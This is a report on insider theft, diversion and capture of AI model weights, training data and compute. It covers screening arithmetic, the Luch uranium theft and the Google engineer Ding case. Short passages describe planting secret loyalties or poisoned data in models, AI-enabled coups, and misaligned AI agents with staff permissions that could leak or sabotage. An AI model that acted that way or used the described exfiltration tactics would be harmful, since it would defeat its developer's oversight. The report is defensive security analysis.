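# Insider capture and misappropriation of AI compute, data and model weights

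## What can be taken, and by whom

Insiders can take or misuse three of an advanced AI developer's assets: the weights of its trained models, the data behind those models, and the computing power that trains and runs them. These insiders include engineers, data contractors, chief executives, government officials and rival groups within a state. RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 specialists for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The specialists disagreed about how feasible many kinds of attack were, but generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk.

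### Weights, data and compute

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The model weights are the numbers that record those strengths. The model acquires its skills through training, in which an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes, over billions or trillions of examples (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). The weights and the code to run them are enough to operate the model. *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), a guide from the British defence institute RUSI, distinguishes the model, meaning the network with its architecture and weights, from the system that developers build around it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that adds a chat window, filters and web access to a model such as GPT-5.

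The weights are valuable because the expensive work of building the model has already gone into them. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Without the weights, a rival who wants an equivalent model has to pay for the chips, gather the data and work out the methods. Someone who has the weights needs only the model's architecture (the arrangement of the network before training), which an expert might infer from the weights, and enough computing power for inference, or running the model. RAND put the cost of inference at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

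The weights of a leading model take up terabytes. During training they sit in the memory of the training cluster, which saves versions to storage at intervals. Afterwards, more copies go to the servers that answer users' requests, often in data centres owned by a cloud company. An insider can also reach models that no customer can. The newest model usually exists only inside the developer for a while. Anthropic, for example, used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). Developers may also hold "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safety filters of the public product.

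Much of a developer's training data comes from public websites or commercial aggregators, so the developer never had exclusive control of it. The raw text is less useful to a thief than the work done on it afterwards. Developers and hired data workers clean the text, remove duplicates, filter out harmful content and label examples, and later collect human judgements of the model's answers. Some of this work is contracted out to other countries, so part of the data is on contractors' systems as well as the developer's own. Customers' records are stored separately and are sensitive for different reasons.

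Compute means the chips, and the time on them, needed to train and run a model. According to Bengio and colleagues, the first and largest stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Some developers own the chips and others rent them from a provider. Developers also need chips to serve customers, run researchers' experiments and power the models their staff use at work, so someone is nearly always waiting for them.

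Insiders can also take know-how, which is closely related to compute, data and model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques that make models better or cheaper, and points out that these are found in code, documents and people's heads. An insider can pass some of them on in conversation. But a stolen technique is useful only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to apply it, whereas a stolen weight file can be used immediately.

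### Who needs access

Very few jobs require reading the whole weight file. Most employees who use a model send it questions and receive answers, as a customer would. A smaller group can fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen examples, and an even smaller group can access the weights. Delaney and colleagues suggest that developers count the people at each of these tiers and report the numbers to regulators. Researchers and engineers all over the company, however, need to know the architecture.

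In May 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described how it controls access to model weights. An employee who wants access must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. More people need access to compute, because researchers must submit jobs to the cluster to do their work, but fewer people decide how much compute each team receives. Senior executives seldom need direct access to any of these assets, but they appoint the people who have it and sign the contracts with cloud companies.

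In this report, an insider is a person whose position gives them legitimate access to an organisation's systems, premises or decisions. The definition includes decisions so that it covers executives and officials who may never log in to a system. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), includes any person who "has or had" authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. That covers vendors, repair staff and former employees.

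It is disputed whether cloud companies' staff count as insiders. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from the premise that a developer's weights are no more secure than the company that hosts them. (The RSP, or Responsible Scaling Policy, is Anthropic's own set of safety rules.) Anthropic had promised protection against corporate spies but had excluded "sophisticated insiders", whom it defined as people with access, or the ability to request access, to systems that process weights. In the comments Habryka, the post's author, argued that ordinary readers take "insider" to mean the developer's own staff, perhaps 50 to 100 people in this case, and that including everyone at Amazon, Google and Microsoft who could get to the machines would raise the number to 2,000 or 3,000. An Anthropic employee took the term to mean people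 with authorised access to the weights, and doubted that thousands of partners' employees had it. Another, the company's deputy head of information security, said its protections also covered cloud environments but gave no details.

Both sides had a point about the wording, and the exchange does not establish whether Anthropic was in breach. But a thief with physical access to a machine starts from a different position than one with permission to open a file, and a host's staff may well have the access without the permission. They count as insiders in this report because their jobs legitimately put them on the premises.

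### Copying, diverting and capturing

Weights and data can be copied while the owner keeps the original, but compute cannot. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes compute as rival, because a chip that is busy with one person's work is unavailable for another's, and excludable, because whoever holds the chip can disconnect it. An intruder on a cluster loses access once the owner notices and closes the account. Published data and methods have little of either property, and removing the original from a website does not remove the copies.

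After a weight file leaks, the developer's own model keeps working as before, so the only signs of loss are traces of the access and the transfer. No one can recall the copy, and whoever holds it can remove its safety training and run it where the developer keeps no logs. By early 2024, RAND had counted one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked irreversibly.

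The contrast has limits. Weights that run to terabytes take time to move, so they are easier to guard than a training trick that fits in a sentence. Diverted compute leaves records of the chips and hours used, but these reveal a diversion only to someone who compares them with the approved purpose, and the user may have written the description of the job. Cutting off access stops further loss but doesn't recover the hours already used. If those hours went into training a private model, the user can copy and keep the resulting file.

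When an insider copies a model's weights, the company still has its model and customers notice nothing. For example, an engineer who maintains the serving machines might copy the weights to a storage account she rents under her own name, then resign a month later.

Diversion is using an organisation's compute for work it did not approve, or moving compute away from its approved purpose. For example, a researcher might book two hundred chips for "evaluation runs" and use them at night to train a share-trading model for his brother's fund. This causes harm even if no file leaves the organisation, and his colleagues wait longer for their own jobs.

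The engineer and the researcher have both committed misappropriation, which means taking or using an asset without authority or beyond the purpose of their access. A chief executive can go further without an obvious breach at any step. Suppose he asks the board to place the newest model and a tenth of the cluster under a strategy office that answers only to him. The board agrees, the lawyers approve the paperwork, and the office spends a year looking for damaging facts about directors who might vote him out. This is capture, which means gaining the power to decide how an asset is used and turning it to private or factional ends.

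Insiders can also alter an asset. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency now warns of people with privileged access poisoning training data or changing a model's parameters. Most such sabotage destroys value without giving anyone control. The exception is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve a particular person or group. Whoever plants one captures part of the model's future use, even without formal authority over the model.

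### Staff, leaders and the state

Staff and contractors work under controls that other people set. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) observes that their legitimate access to systems and data spares them the elaborate intrusions an outsider would need. The main restraint on them is routine workplace supervision, including logs, managers and second approvals. They may also act for an outside party. CISA treats such collusion as a separate category and says that criminals often recruit the insider.

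A developer's leaders, meaning only the executives and directors with real power over it, are in a different position because they set those controls.

A chief executive can grant an exemption, replace a reluctant head of security or decide which team gets the chips. *AI Integrity* (2026) singles out executives for scrutiny and suggests that a sudden jump in capability could expose them to unprecedented temptation or pressure to subvert the most powerful systems, for instance by instilling secret loyalties. No recorded conduct yet supports this prediction about their motives.

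State officials have powers that no company has. A government may be able to take over a data centre or compel its use under legal authority, and an intelligence service may be able to plant or recruit employees. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, including exploiting unpatched software, bribery, armed break-in and military takeover. Its five security levels range from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states, but it mostly assumes that a state attacker is a foreign government working in secret. RAND warns that developers will have a significantly harder time protecting weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power on their own soil. Different parts of a state may also act separately, and a ministry, a military command or a political faction may want the asset partly to keep it from the others.

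### Why legality does not settle the matter

The chief executive with the strategy office had the board's approval by resolution. Similarly, an official with a valid order might use a requisitioned model to monitor political opponents. Having the formal authority to make a decision does not establish that the decision served the purpose of that authority.

New AI laws cover only some insider misuse. Delaney and colleagues explain that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use. Neither law sets a minimum standard for these plans. An executive who used his company's model for his own investments would probably fall outside these provisions, though he might well breach his duties to shareholders.

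Suppose instead that an employee copies the strategy office's usage logs and gives them to a regulator. She has broken a confidentiality rule and gone beyond the purpose of her access, so on a literal reading she has misappropriated data. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) shows that official American definitions rest on authorised access and resulting harm, so they would not excuse her even if she believed she was doing the right thing. This approach is sensible for a security team, which has to limit damage whatever the motive, but it is a poor guide to blame. It also works badly at the top of an organisation, where the person misusing an asset may be the one who decides what the organisation regards as harm. To distinguish the employee from such an executive, one has to ask what the access was for and who gained from its use.

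### Weights and compute together

Model weights are useless without chips to run them, and anyone who has chips but no model must still pay to train one. With both, a small group can run many copies of a capable model at once as researchers, programmers, analysts or hackers. Human staff on that scale would have to be persuaded, and some would refuse or tell outsiders. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* argues on this basis that project leaders, heads of state or military officials could one day seize power with very few accomplices, assuming AI better than top human experts at tasks such as strategic planning and cyber offence. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds people with rogue access to the list of possible plotters. They would start at a disadvantage, because an engineer who leaves with the weights must still find and pay for chips, while a chief executive already has the model and the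 cluster, and a government may be able to requisition both.

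## How insider threats are modelled, and what screening can detect

Most research on insiders examines what known offenders wanted, what had gone wrong in their lives and what their colleagues noticed beforehand. The resulting models describe offenders fairly well but are much less useful for identifying an offender in a workforce where nearly everybody is honest.

### Motives and the critical path

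Counterintelligence officers often sum up spies' motives as MICE, for money, ideology, coercion and ego. Many writers add grievance against the employer. The list comes from case histories, and few cases fit a single heading. Robert Hanssen, for instance, was a senior FBI analyst who spied for Moscow until 2001. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) quotes an official review that attributed his decision to low self-esteem, a wish to prove his intelligence, a lifelong fascination with espionage, the money, and a conviction that he could get away with it.

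A motive alone predicts very little, since most employees would like more money and many have quarrelled with a manager. Shaw and Sellers's 2015 article in a CIA journal, *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, places motives within a longer sequence. First, the person brings a predisposition to the job, such as a personality problem, a record of breaking rules or risky personal connections. A stressor follows, at work or at home. The person then behaves in ways that worry colleagues, and the organisation ignores the behaviour or makes things worse.

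For example, an AI developer hires an engineer who broke security rules in his last job. The company cancels his project and has him report to a former rival. He starts arguing in meetings and asks for access to files his new work does not require. His manager, who needs his code by the end of the month, approves the request and tells nobody.

Each of these elements raises the risk, and they need not occur in a fixed order. For instance, a clumsy reprimand is a poor response to one problem and also a stressor that may lead to the next. CREST's *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security*, a later account of the model from a British research centre, adds the "crime script", the practical steps the insider takes to carry out the act.

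Shaw and Sellers drew on academic studies and in-depth reports of individual cases, according to an extract on the research blog beSpacific. Those sources are a reasonable basis for describing what offenders have in common, but case reports on offenders leave out employees who had the same troubles, behaved just as badly and never took anything.

CERT, a security research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, classifies insider threats by what the insider does. Its main categories are sabotage of computer systems, theft of intellectual property, fraud and espionage. Carnegie Mellon CyLab's *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (2006) is based mainly on CERT's Insider Threat Study, which examined real incidents jointly with the US Secret Service. CISA uses similar categories, but it wrote them as definitions for organisations to plan with and did not derive them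 from a sample of cases. Its categories also cover unintentional harm. *Insider Risk Best Practices* (2025), from ATARC, an American forum for government and industry technologists, follows CISA in dividing unintentional insiders into the negligent and the accidental.

Most misuse of AI assets fits somewhere in these schemes. Copying weights is theft if the copy goes to a rival company and espionage if it goes to a foreign state. Poisoning training data is sabotage, and running a private business on the employer's chips is close to fraud. A chief executive who captures a cluster with his board's approval is much harder to classify. The critical-path model doesn't fit him either, because it assumes an organisation above the offender that could have responded better. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* extends the analysis to AI agents that have staff permissions, on the grounds that they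 too could leak, steal or sabotage.

### The arithmetic of access

Reducing the number of people with access lowers the risk even if nobody can tell who the offender will be. Suppose each person independently has a 0.1% chance of misusing that access in any one year. This figure is illustrative, since no one has measured the rate at AI developers. With *n* people, the chance that at least one does so in a year is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 63% for 1,000 people and about 5% for 50.

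This makes the argument over who counted as an insider at Anthropic look more serious. On the same assumption, the yearly chance of at least one offender would be 5% to 10% for Habryka's figure of 50 to 100 developer staff, and 86% to 95% if including cloud companies' staff brings the number to 2,000 or 3,000. The second range is probably too high, because a technician who can reach a machine may not know how to get a model out of it.

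Two-party authorisation lowers the risk by requiring two willing people for the act, and it lowers it far more when few people have access. The chance that at least two people out of *n* turn in the same year is 1 − 0.999ⁿ − *n* × 0.001 × 0.999ⁿ⁻¹. For 50 people this is about 0.12%, roughly a fortieth of the chance that at least one turns. For 1,000 people it is still 26%.

These figures are too pessimistic in that they count any two willing people, who would still have to find each other. But they are also much too optimistic, because they assume that each person decides to steal independently. An insider who has decided to steal can look for a colleague with debts, or send an approval request with an innocent explanation on a Friday evening. If such an attempt succeeds one time in ten, the chance of a two-person theft among 50 people rises from 0.12% to about 0.5%. If the colleague approves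 everything without reading it, the chance rises to nearly 5%, the same as without the two-person rule. The independent estimate is too low if the first insider's chance of success is more than about one in forty.

Coercion can defeat the two-person rule even when no insider is dishonest. The vault of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland opened only if two managers worked together. In 2004, thieves took both managers' families hostage and left with £26 million, according to Bunn and Sagan. Prosecutors later charged one manager as a willing participant, but the court acquitted him.

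People in the same organisation also go through bad years together. Suppose the 0.1% is an average over a decade, with no risk in nine of the years and a 1% chance that each person turns in the tenth. In that tenth year, the chance that at least two of the 50 turn is 8.9%. Averaged over the decade, this is 0.89% a year, more than seven times the independent estimate, even though the average risk per person is unchanged. A shared grievance has the same effect. Two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards, both Sikhs, conspired to kill her in October 1984, a few months after she had ordered an operation against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar.

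Bunn and Sagan cite a database of insider crime in which conspiracies made up about 10% of cases. In the independent model with 50 people, only about 2.4% of the years with at least one willing person have a second. The comparison is loose, because the database covers many kinds of site and many of the crimes needed only one person, but it doesn't support the assumption of independence. Security specialists still seem to assume independence. In a survey of nuclear security experts from most of the countries that hold weapons-usable material, most rated a single insider as a highly credible threat, and none rated a group that way.

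### Why most alarms are false

Screening tries to identify offenders directly, through checks before hiring or monitoring afterwards. This is difficult mainly because offenders are rare. Suppose a developer has 5,000 staff, five of whom are stealing from it, and a monitoring system that flags 90% of offenders and only 1% of honest employees. These error rates would be excellent for any measure of human behaviour, but the system would flag an average of 4.5 offenders and about 50 honest employees, so only about 8% of the people it flagged would be guilty.

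Catching more offenders barely raises the share of flagged people who are guilty. A system that caught all five would still produce 50 false alarms, and the guilty share would rise only to 9%. Halving the false alarms would raise it to about 15%. For half of the flagged people to be guilty, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09%. The guilty share also depends on the period the false-alarm rate covers. If the system wrongly flags 1% of honest staff every month, it produces about 600 false alarms a year, and the guilty share falls below 1%.

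The same arithmetic applies to the best-known statistics on warning signs. Bunn and Sagan report a study of insider sabotage in which 97% of the offenders had already worried supervisors or colleagues, and 92% of the attacks followed a setback such as a dismissal, dispute or demotion. Both figures describe only offenders, but honest employees have setbacks too. Suppose a company of 5,000 has five offenders, and one in ten of its honest employees has a comparable setback each year. If the company treated every setback as a warning, it would watch about 504 people, including 4.6 of the five offenders, and fewer than 1% of those watched would be guilty.

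A second check on the people already flagged can greatly increase the proportion who are guilty. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are unrelated, about four offenders and half an innocent person remain on average, so nearly 90% of those left are guilty. However, the two checks together miss about one offender in five, and unrelated mistakes are hard to arrange. For example, an approaching deadline may lead an innocent researcher to work at night, download large files and argue with her manager, setting off three different alarms.

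*Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*, a later guide from CERT, recommends that organisations establish a baseline of normal behaviour and combine data from several sources. Given the base rate, an alert from such a system is a reason for a quick and discreet look at the records, but a very weak reason to suspend someone. The guide also advises managers to organise work so that it causes less stress and fewer mistakes, which also helps honest employees.

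Too many false alarms also wear out the people who have to answer them. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12, a nuclear weapons site in Tennessee, and hammered on the wall of a building that held enough uranium for thousands of weapons. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras for checking them had been broken for months. The protesters set off several alarms, but the guards had grown tired of checking alarms. Guards inside the building heard the hammering and assumed it was construction work.

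### The uranium theft at Luch

Nuclear sites have long dealt with theft by insiders. According to Bunn and Sagan, insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. They compared such cases with failures in armies, banks and intelligence agencies, and drew ten lessons, each framed as an assumption to avoid. Because they chose cases that were instructive, their collection doesn't show how often ordinary precautions work.

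One of the first well-documented thefts took place in 1992 at the Luch Scientific Production Association in Podolsk, south of Moscow. Leonid Smirnov, a chemical engineer, had worked there for more than 25 years. *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, an analysis by Camp, a specialist at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, explains that his duties included weighing highly enriched uranium, accounting for it and handing it out to research teams. Smirnov therefore had access to the uranium and also kept the record of how much there was.

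Smirnov gave his own account in a 1996 Frontline interview, *Yuri Smirnov*, whose title gets his first name wrong. He said he panicked because prices were rising far faster than his pay. Then he read a newspaper article about people who had stolen 1,200 grams of uranium, and decided to do the same. He expected to make at most $500, about two years' salary, and wanted a new refrigerator, a gas stove and repairs to his flat.

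Some uranium always spills or sticks to the equipment, and the plant allowed for an "irretrievable loss" of around 3%. By working neatly, Smirnov lost less than this and could keep the difference. When his colleagues went out to smoke, he filled a small glass vial, cleaned the outside, wrapped it in paper and put it in his pocket. The exits had no radiation detectors, and nobody searched his bag. At home he emptied the vial into a jar on his balcony. The next day he took the vial and wrapping back to the plant, where they went into the waste for burning.

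Camp puts the number of thefts between May and September at 25 to 30. *Atomic Theft and Atomic Security* (Mytsykov, 1995), an article by an aide to Russia's prosecutor general, reports that each theft took 50 to 70 grams. Investigators put the total at 1,538 grams of uranium, enriched to about 90%. That averages 51 to 62 grams per theft, which is consistent with Mytsykov's range.

Luch noticed nothing. Smirnov stopped once he had passed the 1,200 grams in the article, and by then his nerves were bad. He packed the uranium into three lead containers and set off for Moscow, where he meant to leave it in a station locker while he looked for a buyer among the city's firms. On the platform at Podolsk he ran into some neighbours who had stolen batteries from the factory where they worked. The police had come for the neighbours and took Smirnov too. When officers turned to his containers, he told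 them what was inside.

Accounts differ on some details. Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* says the police suspected Smirnov himself of stealing equipment. Smirnov and Camp both report a sentence of three years' probation, while PBS's *Avoiding Armageddon* says he served two years. But none of these accounts says the plant's own controls helped catch him.

Camp concludes that a two-person rule, stronger physical security and a better security culture would probably have exposed or prevented the theft. Smirnov worked with the uranium alone, and his colleagues never questioned this. But a second person would not always have been enough. Mytsykov describes a storekeeper at another Russian site, Chelyabinsk-70, who came to an agreement with the plant's engineer and took 5.5 kilograms of unenriched uranium. The store had never carried out an inventory, so investigators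 could not establish whether anything was missing from its books. At Luch itself, a 1994 review found that one storage facility still lacked standard accounting for its uranium.

### Which lessons apply to copies

A stricter inventory could have caught Smirnov, because the plant's stock fell by every gram he took. Copying a weight file leaves the original in place, so a stocktake won't reveal the theft and the developer has to monitor outgoing data instead. An alarm that ignores small transfers has much the same weakness as the plant's loss allowance, because a thief can avoid detection by making many of them. A one-terabyte file split into 25 to 30 portions would need transfers of only 33 to 40 gigabytes each.

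Compute is more like uranium in this respect, since an auditor can look for missing hours. But a generous allowance for losses can hide a diversion here too. If the managers of a 10,000-chip cluster expect to lose 3% of its time to failed jobs, a diversion equivalent to 300 chips could pass as normal wastage.

Smirnov's arrest kept the uranium from reaching a buyer. By his own estimate, a bomb would have needed several times as much, so a buyer would have had to find more. Arresting someone who has copied a complete weight file may not keep it from a buyer, since other copies may exist. Bunn and Sagan's advice to prepare for the failure of prevention is therefore harder to follow for weights. They concede that the options are poor even for nuclear material once it has left the site. Shipping the material in a form that needs chemical processing before it can be used in a weapon is a partial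 remedy. Encrypting a weight file similarly makes it harder to use, unless the thief also has the key.

The lessons about people apply to AI developers with little change, since they do not depend on what the insider is guarding. Guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts in one database of guarded non-nuclear sites. Their counterparts at an AI developer are the administrators who grant access and maintain the logs. Hanssen searched the FBI's database for his name to see whether anyone was investigating him, and an administrator with access to security alerts could check in much the same way. Someone other than these administrators therefore has to review their activity.

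Tests can also give misleading results. At Y-12, the contractor that supplied the guards told them up to three weeks ahead which buildings a mock attack would target and how many attackers to expect. The guards scored "outstanding", and the contractor collected $2.2 million in bonuses. An AI developer that warns its staff about a simulated theft, or ties their pay to the result, should expect inflated scores too.

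Warning signs are useful only if someone acts on them, and often no one has much incentive to. Nidal Hasan, the US Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, had defended suicide bombing in front of colleagues for years, yet his performance reviews stayed positive. Removing him would have been laborious, his specialty was in demand, and he was about to transfer to another base. AI developers compete hard for a small number of researchers, so their managers have an even stronger incentive to overlook warning signs in someone they would struggle to replace.

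### Vetting at AI developers

Bunn and Sagan warn against relying on background checks. Smirnov had been a trusted employee for decades, and nothing in his past would have predicted what he did when inflation destroyed his wages. Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie detector tests. A check at hiring can find existing problems, but not those that arise later as people's circumstances change.

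In *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues nevertheless argue for stronger checks at AI developers. They write that ordinary commercial checks typically cover only criminal records and past employment. An American security clearance also covers finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media, and sometimes involves a polygraph. False answers can carry legal penalties. One option is to extend formal clearances to AI researchers in sensitive roles. Another is to borrow parts of the process, such as checks for links to foreign intelligence services, without issuing a clearance. In either case, the developer would repeat the checks periodically and whenever someone's access changed significantly.

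The proposal came tenth for cost-effectiveness in a ranking based on experts' scores, and did not make the top ten for importance. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI developers. That gives them an interest in several other recommendations, though less obviously in this one.

The paper's examples support different measures. North Korean operatives have obtained remote IT jobs at American companies using stolen identities and AI-generated photographs. Some relied on "laptop farms", where an accomplice in the United States keeps the company's laptops running so that the worker appears to be there. A background check on a stolen identity can come back clean because the real owner has done nothing wrong. The employer needs proof that the applicant is the person named on the form, for instance through an interview in person and collection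 of the laptop at the office, which is far less intrusive than a clearance. The paper's other example is the former Google engineer Linwei Ding, convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for the benefit of China. He was a genuine employee, so continuing checks on outside interests are more relevant to a case like his.

Questions about foreign contacts may turn into discrimination by nationality. They weigh most heavily on staff with families abroad, and can lead to suspicion that the evidence doesn't support. American prosecutors indicted Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, for stealing weapons designs to share with China. They never proved this in court, and the judge apologised to him for his treatment. More recently, prosecutors have accused Abdulrahman Alfozan of bugging an OpenAI conference room. In October 2026 his lawyer urged people not to make assumptions based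 on his Saudi nationality, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI conference room*.

Supporters of vetting can reply that a good check examines a person's particular circumstances, such as undisclosed payments or threats against relatives. The low base rate of offenders is another reason for them not to use nationality as a test. Even if 2,000 of a developer's 5,000 staff were foreign nationals and all five offenders were among them, 1,995 of the 2,000 would be innocent.

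Fear of seeming to discriminate can also do harm. Some officers held back from disciplining Hasan because he was a Muslim, although his statements would have been alarming from anyone. After the Golden Temple operation, officials suggested moving Indira Gandhi's Sikh guards to the outer perimeter of her compound. She refused, saying that she could not then claim to be secular, and Bunn and Sagan treat her decision as a mistake. Her case shows that rejecting group-based restrictions can do harm, but it is weak support for a standing rule against any group of employees, because the proposal followed death threats and a specific, violent event.

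Screening also raises privacy concerns. An employer that holds records of its staff's debts, psychiatric treatment and private messages can misuse them, or lose them to the same spies it is worried about. Employees who expect questions about treatment may avoid seeking it, which would leave the employer with more untreated staff and less information about them. The usual response is to limit the deepest checks to the few people with the most sensitive access. Gekker and colleagues propose several levels of clearance, matched to what each person needs to see. This spares most staff the deepest checks, but the rest face the same intrusion. A government agency or other outside body could also investigate and give the employer only the result.

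Gekker and colleagues accept that excessive restrictions could slow research and make a developer less attractive to talented staff. They also warn of single points of failure, such as an essential job that only one person is cleared to do. The main answer is again to limit the number of cleared roles, which the access arithmetic also supports. But an approval rule needs enough cleared people to cover nights, holidays and resignations. If there are too few, managers will be tempted to grant exceptions.

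## What insiders have taken from AI companies so far

Most public knowledge of insider theft at AI companies comes from American court records. It is incomplete because a company that discovers a theft may prefer to dismiss the employee quietly. Four cases cover most of the kinds of theft alleged so far. Prosecutors have convicted an engineer at Google and charged another at OpenAI. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and Scale AI, which prepares training data for other developers, have each sued a former employee. The Google case is the best established, because a jury heard the evidence and a judge then reviewed it.

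### Three offences

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 made the theft of trade secrets a federal crime in the United States. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant took or copied the secret without permission, intended to benefit someone other than the owner, and knew or intended that this would harm the owner. The maximum sentence is ten years per count. The owner can also sue under a 2016 law. Civil cases require less proof, and the court can order the return of files within days.

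Economic espionage is similar to trade secret theft, but prosecutors must also show that the defendant knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent of one. Stealing for a foreign company is not enough by itself. The maximum penalty rises to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine.

Interception means using a device to capture other people's private conversations. Federal law generally lets someone record a meeting he is taking part in, but it forbids him to hide a recorder in a room and leave. The law applies regardless of the conversation's subject or value, so prosecutors can bring an interception charge before they know what is on the recordings or who was going to hear them. The charge carries up to five years in prison.

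### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Ding as a software engineer in 2019. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* says his job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware and software of the company's supercomputing data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the secrets he stole described Google's custom AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. These were instructions for building and running a cluster, and he did not take a model.

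Accounts of how much the ex-Google engineer took differ because they count different things. Prosecutors put the total at 1,255 documents, or roughly 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The Justice Department counts more than 2,000 pages of confidential information containing trade secrets. The jury had a little over 100 documents to review, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

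Ding copied text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. According to the indictment, he made the first upload on 21 May 2022 and the last on 2 May 2023, an average of about 25 documents a week. Each PDF was a new file, so a system that tracked the original documents would probably not have recognised it. The personal account was also with Google Cloud, so uploads to it from a Google engineer's laptop would hardly have looked odd.

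Meanwhile, around June 2022, he was discussing becoming chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company. He travelled to China late that year and began attending investor meetings. In 2023 he founded his own company there, Zhisuan, to build systems for training large models, and he told potential investors that he could copy and modify Google's technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports prosecutors' claims that he did not tell Google about his connection to either company, and that an intern used his identification card at the office while he was in China so that he would appear to be at work.

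According to CBS News' *Former Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for Chinese firms*, Google found the uploads only after learning that Ding had presented himself as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. Around the same time, he told his manager he was leaving and booked a one-way flight to Beijing. By then, about a year and a half had passed since the first upload. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer. The FBI searched his home in early January 2024, and federal agents arrested him two months later.

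At trial, Ding's defence argued that many Google employees and contractors could open most of the documents, and that no evidence showed he had sold or used them. The argument about access was legally serious because information that a company shares too freely may not qualify as a trade secret. The jury rejected the defence and, in January 2026, after an 11-day trial, convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, with one count of each for every category of secret.

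Judge Vince Chhabria has since overturned half of that verdict. In June he refused Ding a new trial. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes him as finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan. But on 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. Descriptions of Ding as convicted of stealing for China, which were common earlier in the year, are now out of date.

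The espionage counts failed because the charged thefts ended in April 2023, while prosecutors' best evidence of Ding's interest in the Chinese state came from that autumn, when he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai. To get around this, they pointed to the December download, which came after the application. Chhabria doubted that moving already stolen files to another device was a new theft, and said prosecutors had never presented it to the jury as one anyway. In the order, excerpted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he wrote that none of Ding's colleagues in China appeared to have government ties. In his view, Ding had merely come to hope by late 2023 that he could "make money off the Chinese government".

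Ding's disorganisation also helped him. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Judge Chhabria calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Two lawyers, Adams and Brown (2026), conclude in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of his purpose. Yet at sentencing, less than two weeks after the judge's first description, Chhabria called the same conduct a "systematic, brazen effort". Both descriptions can be right if the first refers to Ding's plans for the documents and the second to the copying.

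A comparable case outside AI had the opposite outcome. Xiaoqing Zheng, an engineer at GE Power, used encryption to hide files on turbine technology and sent them to himself and a partner in China. Midpage's *United States v. Zheng* (2024) summarises his appeal. The jury convicted him of conspiring to commit economic espionage, but acquitted him or failed to agree on several other charges. Zheng had sought partnerships and money from Chinese government bodies. A conspiracy charge also requires an agreement, which prosecutors can prove from the whole course of a scheme, whereas with Ding they had to tie the intent to the week of a particular upload.

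On 1 September 2026, Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*, from the Vietnamese news site Soha, reports that prosecutors had asked for 70 months in prison and the defence for three months of home confinement. The recommended range was zero to six months, which Chhabria considered too lenient. Ding must also pay Google about $190,000. He was fined $25,000 according to Mint, but $2,500 according to Soha and Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that by October he was appealing against his conviction.

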